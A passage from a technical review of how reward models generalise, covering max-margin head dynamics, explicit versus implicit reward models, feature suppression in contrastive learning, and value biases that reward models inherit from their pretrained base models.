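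Further steps add more in the same direction, and they never quite stop, because larger weights always widen the gap and lower the loss. The same happens with any set of pairs that some head can rank perfectly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights then grow without limit while their direction settles on the max-margin solution. For a reward head, Razin and colleagues write this solution as

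$$w^* = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \langle w,\; h^+ - h^- \rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every pair}$$

These are the smallest weights that give every pair a gap of at least 1. For the single pair they are $(0.2, 0.4, 0)$, which gives a gap of $0.2 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1$. A long wrong answer now scores 0.8, higher than the 0.2 for a short correct one.

If we add a second pair in which the chosen response is correct but one unit shorter than the rejected one, the difference for that pair is $(1, -1, 0)$. Any weight on length would raise the margin on one pair and lower it on the other, so the max-margin head becomes $(1, 0, 0)$.

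| Response | Features | Score after the first pair | Score after both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, wrong, fluent | (0, 2, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Short, correct, fluent | (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Long, wrong, gibberish | (0, 2, −3) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Short, correct, garbled | (1, 0, −3) | 0.2 | 1 |

The second pair separates correctness from a feature that happened to accompany it, as the optimistic view of reward models expects varied data to do. But the responses within each pair are equally fluent, so the weight on fluency stays at zero and the model never penalises gibberish. Adding more pairs of equally fluent responses would not change this.

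The features in this example are perpendicular, but real features may not be. If fluency shifted the base model's representation of a response partly along the correctness direction, the head $(1, 0, 0)$ would also reward fluency, even though no pair tested it.

### How far real training is from the limit

In the max-margin limit, the frequency of each kind of pair doesn't matter. One pair with the difference $(1, -1, 0)$ would cancel the weight on length even among ten thousand pairs with the difference $(1, 2, 0)$. But Soudry and colleagues also show that convergence to this limit is very slow, and Zhao describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly turning it. Reward models usually train on each pair once. Early in training the head is close to an average of the differences, so the proportions matter a great deal. With nine pairs whose difference is $(1, 2,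 0)$ and one whose difference is $(1, -1, 0)$, the average is $(1, 1.7, 0)$. A head pointing in that direction scores the long wrong answer 3.4 times as high as the short correct one.

Labellers also disagree, so often no head can rank every pair correctly and the best weights are finite. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, work out where the head ends up if training also penalises large weights. With the simplest penalty, of strength $\lambda$, the best head satisfies

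$$w^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, g \cdot (h^+ - h^-)\,\big]$$

The head is then an average of the difference vectors, each weighted by $g$, the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice. The result therefore depends on the mix of pairs as well as the directions they cover.

Li and colleagues saw this when they trained two reward heads on a frozen vision-language model, a network that reads images and text. Each head learned from 15,000 pairs, in which the chosen response was an image caption from the web and the rejected one was an altered copy, for instance with a red fence turned blue. One head's training set contained the edits that most reduced a standard measure of fit between image and text, and the other's contained the edits that reduced it least. The heads were almost equally accurate on one benchmark, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On a second benchmark, one head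 scored 72.0% at judging hallucinations (claims the image doesn't support) and 63.4% at judging reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%. The heads had learned different rewards from the same kind of edit on the same base model, and their accuracy on the first benchmark did not reveal the difference.

### Subtle differences produce small steps

The step equation also produces larger updates for obvious contrasts. The head's weights move by a distance of $\eta\, g\, \|h^+ - h^-\|$, so if the model is equally wrong about two pairs, the pair whose representations are further apart moves the weights more. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares a safety pair, in which one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, with a coding pair, in which one of two nearly identical programs contains a bug. The safety responses' representations are far apart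 and the programs' are close together, although the bug makes its program useless.

Xie and colleagues measured the effect on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs. Among pairs with nearly the same score gap, gradients grew steadily with the distance between the two responses' representations. Pairs that tested reasoning had the shortest distances and the smallest gradients. This relation is exact for the head, but for the rest of the network they derive only an upper bound, which holds if the network is sufficiently smooth.

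They then divided each pair's loss by its distance relative to a running average, so that the size of each step depended mainly on the model's error. Across two base models and two training sets, accuracy rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points on reasoning pairs and by 1.2 to 1.7 points on average. The labels and responses were the same in both conditions, so standard training had missed usable information in the data about fine errors. A reward model may therefore favour a broad difference in style over a decisive factual error even if its training pairs contain both.

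### How a preference carries over to new words

The equation depends on the representations of the responses rather than their words, which complicates the view it has mostly supported so far, that a reward model learns only the contrasts in its data. Suppose a base model represents "yes" and "absolutely" similarly, and does the same for "no" and "nope". Training on a pair in which "yes" beats "no" then also raises the score of "absolutely" relative to that of "nope", even if neither word occurs in the training data, because the difference vector contains whatever the representation encodes, including meaning.

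Razin and colleagues tested this by comparing two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model has a reward head, like all those described so far. An implicit reward model has none, and computes its score from the probability that a language model gives to the response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_0$ is a copy of it from before training (the reference model), and $\beta$ is a constant. Direct Preference Optimization trains this reward. The two kinds of reward model can share the same base model, pairs and loss, and differ only in how they turn the network's activations into a score.

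That difference changes what carries over. Holding the representations fixed, Razin and colleagues find that the change in an implicit model's score depends on how the tokens of the unseen response match those of the training responses. For a token $a$ in the unseen response and a token $b$ in the chosen one, the similarity of their contexts is multiplied by

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p_b(a) - p_a(b) + \sum_v p_a(v)\,p_b(v)$$

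where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the positions of $a$ and $b$, and $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose "yes" and "certainly" each have a probability of 0.4 at both positions, with the remainder spread thinly over many other words. If both tokens are "yes", $\rho$ is about $1 - 0.8 + 0.32 = 0.52$. If one is "yes" and the other "certainly", it is about $-0.48$. Rewarding "yes" therefore lowers the score of "certainly", because the probabilities must add up to one and the two words compete for the same place.

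Razin and colleagues also analyze the simplest case, in which every response is a single token and the test responses never occur in training. They prove that the implicit model's accuracy on the test responses stays at exactly 50%, while the explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the max-margin head ranks correctly.

### The paraphrase experiment

Razin and colleagues ran a controlled test using prompts that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four chosen responses that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". The test also used paraphrases of these responses, including "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models, with three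 random seeds each.

Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were 100% accurate, while the implicit models were 2.2% accurate for training prompts and 1.9% for test prompts. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had reversed the preference, as expected from a negative $\rho$. Razin and colleagues also computed the max-margin head from the representations the models had before reward training. It ranked every paraphrased pair correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others. The base models therefore already represented the distinction between agreement and disagreement, and training on the pairs only had to select it.

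However, the test uses only two paraphrases on each side. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training responses, and this overlap may have contributed to the implicit models' reversal. The models would still be relying on particular tokens, but the overlap might make the effect look stronger than it usually is.

### Translation and new subjects

Razin and colleagues' larger experiment gives less extreme results. They trained both kinds of model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, and they added tests in mathematics and programming.

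| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models do better whenever the wording changes and the subject stays the same. But they still lose 6.5 points under paraphrase and 9 to 11 under translation, so part of what they learned was tied to the wording. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found only one that changed the meaning, so bad paraphrases explain little of the 6.5-point loss.

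The advantage disappears on new subjects. Explicit models trained on general chat are close to guessing on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Training the same six language models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions, raised their accuracy on the RewardBench pairs to 98.8%. The base models could therefore support the distinction between correct and incorrect solutions, but training on chat pairs had not made the score depend on it. We can't tell from these figures whether the models learned to score correctness itself or some other feature that correct solutions share in both mathematics datasets. Training on mathematics didn't carry over to general chat either, since the resulting explicit models were 48.7% accurate on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models sometimes do better on new subjects.

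Razin and colleagues rule out one popular explanation for the implicit models' weakness, that such models have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both implicit and explicit models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models were 99.3% accurate on new examples, slightly better than the explicit ones, but failed to produce a single correct cycle. The gap between the two kinds of model on UltraFeedback remained when Razin and colleagues removed the reference model from the implicit score.

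*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. An implicit model with 8 billion parameters averages 55.4% on it, while two explicit models of the same size average 70.0% and 68.0%. The evidence is weaker because the three models had different training data.

### When the representation changes too

In ordinary training, a step changes the representation of the unseen response as well as the head. If $J$ denotes how a response's representation responds to small changes in the network's parameters, the chain rule gives, for a small step,

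$$\Delta r \approx \eta\, g\,\Big[\langle \bar h,\; h^+ - h^- \rangle + w^\top \bar J\,(J^+ - J^-)^\top w\Big]$$

The first term is the same as before. The second depends on the architecture and is much harder to interpret. Because the same parameters compute every representation, the second term can raise or lower the score of gibberish even if no pair differs in fluency. Training can also change the features or even remove one from the representation.

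Razin and colleagues trained all parameters in their experiments, and the explicit and implicit models still differed under rewording as the fixed-representation analysis predicts. They conclude that the additional terms don't counteract the mechanism. This conclusion is reasonable for rewording, particularly since the max-margin head computed from the untrained representations predicted the paraphrase results well. But they didn't measure how much of the change in scores came from the head and how much from the network beneath it. They also didn't test whether a direction along which no pair differs keeps its starting weight when all parameters are trained.

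Other experiments show that changes to the representation can matter a great deal. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of turning a 2-billion-parameter language model into a reward model using 400,000 pairs. The first kept the network frozen and trained a small nonlinear head on top of it. The second trained everything. The third also trained everything, but kept the original output layer and added a loss that trained the network to remain able to generate the chosen responses.

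| Training | Same source as the training pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Whole network | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Whole network with text-generation loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

Training the whole network helped most on pairs from the same source. The text-generation loss helped more on the two unfamiliar test sets, adding 6.4 and 2.2 points, than on the familiar one, where it added 1.1. Yang and colleagues argue that a randomly initialised head can distort what the base model had learned. This could happen through the second term above, which shifts the network's representations along the head's current weights, which are arbitrary at first. The text-generation loss also gives the network more signal from the chosen responses, so preserving old features may not explain the whole gain.

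How much accuracy a reward model loses when only its head is trained also depends on the pairs. When Li and colleagues used 15,000 ready-made preference pairs about images, training the whole network instead of the head alone raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. On their own pairs of original and altered captions, training only a head on the frozen network worked as well as training the whole network.

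## Which features contrastive training keeps and which it drops

Training that changes a network's representation can leave out a feature that would have helped predict the labels, a failure called feature suppression. Most theory and experiments on it concern image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. For images, a matching pair is usually two altered copies of one picture, perhaps one cropped and one recoloured, and the non-matching examples are copies of other pictures.

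The usual objective is the InfoNCE loss. For an input $x$ (the anchor), a matching input $x^+$ (the positive) and $m$ non-matching inputs $x_i^-$ (the negatives), it is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The loss is low when the anchor's embedding is closer to the positive's than to any negative's, and a lower temperature puts more weight on the examples that most resemble the anchor. With a single negative, the loss becomes

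$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x^+) - f(x)\cdot f(x^-)}{\tau}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with similarities in place of scores, which is why results on image encoders might apply to reward models.

### Equal loss, different features

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, define an encoder as suppressing a feature if its embeddings have exactly the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. For example, if circles and squares have the same distribution of embeddings, no probe can read shape from an embedding. They define an encoder as distinguishing a feature if inputs with different values of that feature always have embeddings in separate regions.

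With very many negatives, the InfoNCE loss approaches, up to a constant, the sum of two terms:

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}$$

The first term, alignment, is lowest when matching inputs have identical embeddings. The second, uniformity, is lowest when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere of possible values.

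Suppose that colour and shape vary independently, that the alterations change neither, and that the values of each are spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding. Then an encoder that outputs only colour minimises both terms of the loss, and so does one that outputs only shape. Robinson and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that, for any feature, some encoder with the lowest possible loss suppresses it and another distinguishes it. More data would not favour either encoder. The argument requires that a single feature can fill the embedding completely.

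In Proposition 2, Robinson and colleagues prove that every optimal encoder suppresses features that stay constant within each comparison. For example, if the anchor, the positive and all the negatives have the same colour, colour can't help to pick out the match, and the encoder suppresses it. The proof relies on uniformity, which requires the embeddings within each colour to cover the whole sphere evenly, so red pictures end up distributed exactly like blue ones.

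### Colour, shape and texture

Robinson and colleagues tested these ideas on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten possible values for each. They trained 33 encoders with different settings, then fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's embeddings to see how well it could recover each feature. Encoders with lower InfoNCE loss had lower error for colour but higher error for shape and texture. In a similar test of seven encoders on photographs overlaid with handwritten digits, those with lower loss recognised the digit better and the object worse. The encoders' different settings may explain part of these correlations. Ten colours can't fill a sphere, so the experiment shows a tendency of real training but doesn't test Proposition 1 directly.

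In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) also trained encoders on Trifeature. With SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, a linear classifier recovered colour 100% of the time, texture 92% and shape 44%. With MoCo-v2, which uses the same kind of loss, it recovered colour 100% of the time, texture 99% and shape 85%. So how much an encoder drops depends on training details as well as the loss, as we'd expect if many different encoders are optimal.

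Hard negatives are non-matching examples that resemble the anchor. When Robinson and colleagues made the negatives harder, or lowered the temperature, the encoders represented shape and texture better and colour worse. Proposition 2 suggests that this happens because negatives that share the anchor's colour force the encoder to use other features and remove the reason to keep colour. Zhang and colleagues avoid the trade-off by training in stages. They group the embeddings from one stage into clusters, draw the next stage's negatives only from the anchor's own cluster, and join the embeddings from all stages. Robinson and colleagues instead shift the embeddings during training, moving the positive away from the anchor and the negatives towards it, so that the features already in use are no longer enough to tell the positive from the negatives. This improved the readout of shape, texture and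 colour at once.

### A shortcut added to captions

These encoders started from random weights, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained network. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) compared the two starting points using CLIP, a large pretrained model that matches images with captions, and VSE++, a smaller model that they trained from scratch. They gave each image its own number, which they added as handwritten digits on the image and as extra tokens in its captions. A model could then match images with captions using the numbers alone.

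The test used images and captions without numbers. The models' score is the sum of six percentages, which measure how often the right match is among the top 1, 5 or 10 results when searching for an image's caption or a caption's image. The maximum score is therefore 600.

| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | Numbers plus reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 |
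| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 |

When a shared number identified each matching image and caption, VSE++ learned almost nothing except the numbers, although the pictures and captions still matched in all the ordinary ways. CLIP kept much more, but fine-tuning left it worse at matching than it had been before. Its performance did not fall when the numbers appeared only on the images or only in the captions, or when every pair had the same number. The harm therefore came from the numbers identifying the match, not from the clutter they added.

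The reconstruction loss requires the caption's embedding to keep enough information to reconstruct another language model's representation of the caption. It helps in a similar way to the text-generation loss Yang and colleagues added to reward training. Robinson and colleagues' method of shifting embeddings raised CLIP's score on Flickr30k from 436.7 to 495.2 but left VSE++'s score near zero. Bleeker and colleagues measured matching but did not probe what remained inside CLIP, so some of the lost features may have survived in its earlier layers.

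### Features that are present but not required

Adding training data can bring back one missing feature while weakening another. Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, studied an audio encoder attached to a frozen pretrained model. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised the encoder's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion from 34.8% to 21.1%.

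Tonmoy then tried two remedies. The first used 7,442 recordings of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in six emotional tones. After 150 training steps, emotion accuracy was 50.8% and keyword accuracy was still 84.5%. The second used 29,428 clips whose captions all named an emotion or a vocal expression such as crying. After the same number of passes through the data, it left emotion accuracy at 21.0%. In this second set, the encoder could match a clip to a caption about a man yelling near ducks by detecting the ducks. The actors' words varied little between recordings, so the encoder needed tone of voice to find the match.

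To test this explanation, Tonmoy kept the second set of clips but replaced its 25,392 distinct captions with 16 short labels for emotional tone. Emotion accuracy rose to 31.0%, against 22.1% in the control runs, but the gain on a second emotion benchmark was only about two points. Grouping clips with similar captions to make the negatives harder had no effect, because small differences in wording still distinguished the clips. The short labels turn the task into something close to emotion classification, so they change the supervision as well as the structure of the data.

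Other recent papers study why training favours one useful feature over another. *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) models how the alterations used to produce matching pairs affect which features cluster together. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) builds on a result by Xue and colleagues that gradient descent favours features with a stronger signal relative to noise. The paper proves that when a clip has two sound sources, the one that starts with the closer match between sound and image comes to dominate. Part of this winner-take-all effect comes from a mask in the model that ordinary contrastive learning lacks.

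Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat supervised learning as data compression. A complex feature is worth learning if it shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. The saving on the labels grows with more data, so their theory predicts that learners move from simple shortcuts to complex features as data increase. This theory is closer to reward modelling than InfoNCE theory is, because it concerns labelled examples.

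A suppressed feature may also remain in the embedding in a form the output doesn't use. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, count a feature as suppressed if no linear combination of the embedding's entries reproduces it exactly, but the embedding may still determine the feature. For example, if a response is true exactly when two entries have the same sign, a nonlinear probe can recover truth perfectly, but a linear reward head can't. This definition suits reward models better than Robinson and colleagues' stricter one because a reward head is linear.

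*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits an experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Their classifiers relied entirely on the digits, so replacing the photographs had no effect. But the strongest components inside such networks respond to the photographs. In a much simpler model, *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that training can suppress a feature in the output by changing only the output layer and its constant offset. In some of these models, restoring the old offset made the feature detectable again. However, the researchers had fixed the encoder, so training could not have removed the information it encoded.

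### When contrastive learning recovers the underlying factors

Under other assumptions, contrastive learning keeps everything. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, suppose that each input comes from a set of hidden factors, such as an object's position and the direction of the light. They prove that an encoder with the lowest InfoNCE loss recovers all the factors, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. The theorem assumes that:

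- the factors are evenly distributed over a sphere, and the embedding has the same dimension as that sphere;
- different factors always produce different inputs;
- the factors of a matching pair differ slightly, following a known bell-shaped distribution on the sphere that the loss also assumes;
- the number of negatives is unlimited, and training finds the minimum.

Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Proposition 1 because the two results rest on different assumptions. In Robinson and colleagues' setup, the embedding has room for only one of several features, and matching pairs share every feature exactly. In Zimmermann and colleagues' setup, the embedding has room for all the factors, and matching pairs differ slightly. Those small differences provide information about the distances between factor values, and an encoder that ignored a factor would get those distances wrong.

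In simulations with ten-dimensional factors, a linear regression on the embedding explained 99.4% of the variation in the factors when the assumptions held, and at least 98% in several cases where they did not. The regression explained far less when the factors varied less across the whole dataset than within matching pairs, because matching and non-matching pairs then look alike.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the factors into content, which matching pairs share exactly, and style, which can change between them. They prove that training recovers all the content, up to an invertible transformation, and drops the style. The theorem requires a smooth and invertible process from factors to inputs, some chance for every style factor to change, an embedding exactly as large as the content,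 and a loss that rewards both alignment and spread.

In their experiment with rendered images of seven kinds of object, what the encoder learned depended on how the matching pairs were altered. When the pairs differed only by small crops, the embedding predicted background colour perfectly but object class only 14% of the time, which is chance. Adding colour distortion raised class accuracy to 100% and removed almost all information about background colour from the embedding. Class counted as content in both cases because neither alteration changes it, but the encoder learned it only when background colour could no longer identify the match. The theorem doesn't cover the failure with crops alone, because class isn't a continuous factor and the embedding's size was fixed at eight. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) extends this line of work from contrastive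 learning to supervised classification.

### How much carries over to reward models

A reward model's score is $w \cdot h$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the embedding of the prompt and response and $w$ is the head's weight vector. The same $w$ acts as the anchor for every pair, while a contrastively trained image encoder has a new anchor for each example. The image encoder's embeddings must be detailed enough to pick one picture out of many, whereas a reward model only has to give each response a single score.

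Preference labels indicate which response in a pair should score higher. Any feature that distinguishes images can lower the InfoNCE loss, whatever value it takes, but a feature lowers the Bradley-Terry loss only if it helps predict which response is preferred. Reward training can therefore leave a feature unused even if it varies in every pair.

On the other hand, labels remove much of the ambiguity in Proposition 1. Suppose that better formatting adds 1.5 to a response's log-odds of winning and a correct citation adds 0.5. In every pair, one response has better formatting and one has a correct citation, and half the time it is the same response. The lowest average loss is 0.474 for a model that uses both features and 0.492 for one that uses formatting alone, so minimising the loss favours using both. But both models pick the winner in 80.6% of new pairs, because formatting always outweighs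 the citation, and their accuracy would differ only on pairs with equally good formatting.

On Kasetty and colleagues' account, the second feature is worth learning if it saves more bits in total than it requires. Over 30,000 pairs, it saves roughly 800 bits. Connecting a citation check that the base model already performs to the score might take fewer bits than that, while a check that training had to build from nothing would probably take more. Proposition 1 carries over fully only if two features always differ together and in the same proportion. Reward models that use either feature then fit the data equally well, which is the zero-connectivity case that Pukdee and colleagues describe.

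Proposition 2 applies only partly to reward models. A feature that is constant within every pair still provides no direct training signal, but the Bradley-Terry loss has no uniformity term, so it doesn't force the feature out of the hidden representation. The reward head may also keep its initial weight on the feature, leaving the model with a preference that the training data never tested. That could do more harm than if the feature were missing.

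Reward training also has no exact counterpart to hard negatives. In InfoNCE, negatives that are more similar to the anchor get a larger share of the gradient, whereas in reward training, a pair with similar representations changes the head less. Matching pairs on length rules out length as an explanation for the label, but without a uniformity term, it doesn't remove length from the representation the way hard negatives can remove colour.

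The recovery theorems don't apply to the score, because one number can't preserve several independent factors. They also depend on what matching inputs share, while a reward model learns from how the chosen and rejected responses differ. The closest equivalent is Dumoulin and colleagues' proof that the score can recover a judge's implicit preference distribution, but it doesn't cover the factors behind the judge's choices. The loss acts on the score, and neither the suppression theorems nor the recovery theorems establish what happens in the hidden representation one layer below.

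All these theorems describe the lowest possible loss, but reward models often start from a pretrained model and train for only one pass through the pairs. CLIP's results suggest that pretraining protects many features but not all. Short training isn't necessarily harmless, because 150 steps on about 19,000 examples changed what the audio encoder represented in Tonmoy's experiment. However, that training updated newly added parts on a frozen base, and it restored a feature instead of removing one.

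To show suppression in reward models, researchers would have to train copies of one base model on separate sets of pairs in which a chosen feature is constant, duplicates an easier feature, or is needed to predict the label. They would also have to fit linear and nonlinear probes before training and at several points during it, and check whether the score changes when only that feature changes. If both kinds of probe recovered less of the feature after training began, that would be evidence of suppression. If the probes still recover the feature but the score doesn't respond to it, the reward model has kept the feature without using it.

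## What the pretrained model brings to the scores

A reward model gives a response a score even when its training pairs don't determine what that score should be. If the base model determines the score in those cases, disagreements between reward models should depend on which base models they were built from. Researchers first found such disagreements in the scores of single-word responses.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

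*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search. A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, usually a word or part of one. The researchers had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There are about 128,000 such responses for a model built on Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, and 256,000 for one built on Gemma 2, Google's. Many of the tokens are scraps of code, emoji or words in other languages, but the search is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, and nobody has to guess in advance which preferences to test.

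They searched ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, including two that one developer had trained on the same preference data. Of these two, the model built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, followed closely by "wonder", "hope" and "bliss". The model built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top, although "love" scored well too.

The Gemma-based model also gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both put some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", near the bottom. Christian and colleagues think this probably comes from the training data, where such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses. If so, the models learned this fault from contrasts in that data rather than inheriting it from the base models.

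The 2025 study is weak evidence about base models in general. When the researchers tried to predict how similar two models' token rankings were, closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard had a coefficient of 0.69, while sharing a base model had a coefficient of only 0.05. The two factors are hard to separate because three of the four Gemma-based models ranked above every Llama-based one on the leaderboard.

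### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured the difference between love and freedom more systematically. They used a dictionary, compiled and validated by psychologists, of words for two broad kinds of value. Agency concerns individual goals ("success", "capability"), and communion concerns relationships ("friends", "love"). They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared how high each model ranked the two kinds of word.

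When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. Word frequency alone would not explain the reversal, because a model that favored common words would rank them highly for either question. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the values), which is usually considered moderate.

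Both families favoured communion over agency in their ten highest-scoring tokens, but Gemma-based models did so more strongly. On average, those ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based ones.

A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less clear results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect which words a model scores highly in any answer rather than which words it scores as good.

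The split between agency and communion existed before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked up the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama favoured agency words and Gemma favoured communion words. This pattern, including the same reversal, appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

They also compared the two language models across their whole shared vocabulary, using the log-ratio of their probabilities as an implicit reward. Used directly, this ratio gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. So they weighted it by the token's average probability:

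$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. To check the measure, the researchers tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered all ten. Of the roughly 85,500 tokens shared by the original Gemma 2B and Llama 3B, "Freedom" had the highest value and "Love" the second lowest, with only a formatting mark below it. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). The gap tended to grow with model size, so larger base models don't obviously solve the problem.

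### Identical pairs, different base models

The ten public reward models differ in size, developer and training data as well as in base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B using the same pairs, Bradley-Terry loss and settings. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and repeated the token search on the saved copies.

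With about 77,000 pairs from the public Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the first saved copy and narrowed over the next few. It stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. The largest changes in word scores brought the two models closer together. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy".

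Leftover random weights in the reward head could make any two reward models differ, but they wouldn't explain why the difference matches the base models' probabilities.

The researchers also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback, and found that the amount of data mattered but its source made little difference. Reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, a figure specific to these two base models and this dimension of value. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the others did not narrow during training on Skywork, and persisted after 100,000 pairs.

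The largest dataset was used outside the study's own experiments, by Yang and colleagues, who trained public reward models on more than 630,000 pairs with their text-generation loss. The Llama-based and Gemma-based versions still differed strikingly. The loss is designed to preserve what the base model has learned, so it may well preserve the base model's preferences too, including unwanted ones. But without a comparison model trained on the same pairs without that loss, we can't say how much of the gap the loss caused.

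The in-house models were small, and training changed only low-rank matrices added to the network. Training every parameter might shift inherited preferences faster.

### How far one-word answers generalise

Preference pairs usually contain whole replies, so a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever is very different from anything in them. Preferences inherited from the pretrained model should be strongest for such answers, because the pairs constrain their scores least. The effect could be much smaller for a page of tax advice. Testing one-word answers also limits the questions researchers can ask, and tokens are hard to compare between models that split words differently.

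Some evidence suggests that the pattern isn't confined to single words. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used a search technique from jailbreaking research to find high-scoring responses of several tokens, and these resembled the one-token results. In 2026 they called this evidence preliminary. They also expect the bias to reach assistants trained with these rewards, but they infer this from the top-scoring tokens and did not train an assistant to test it.

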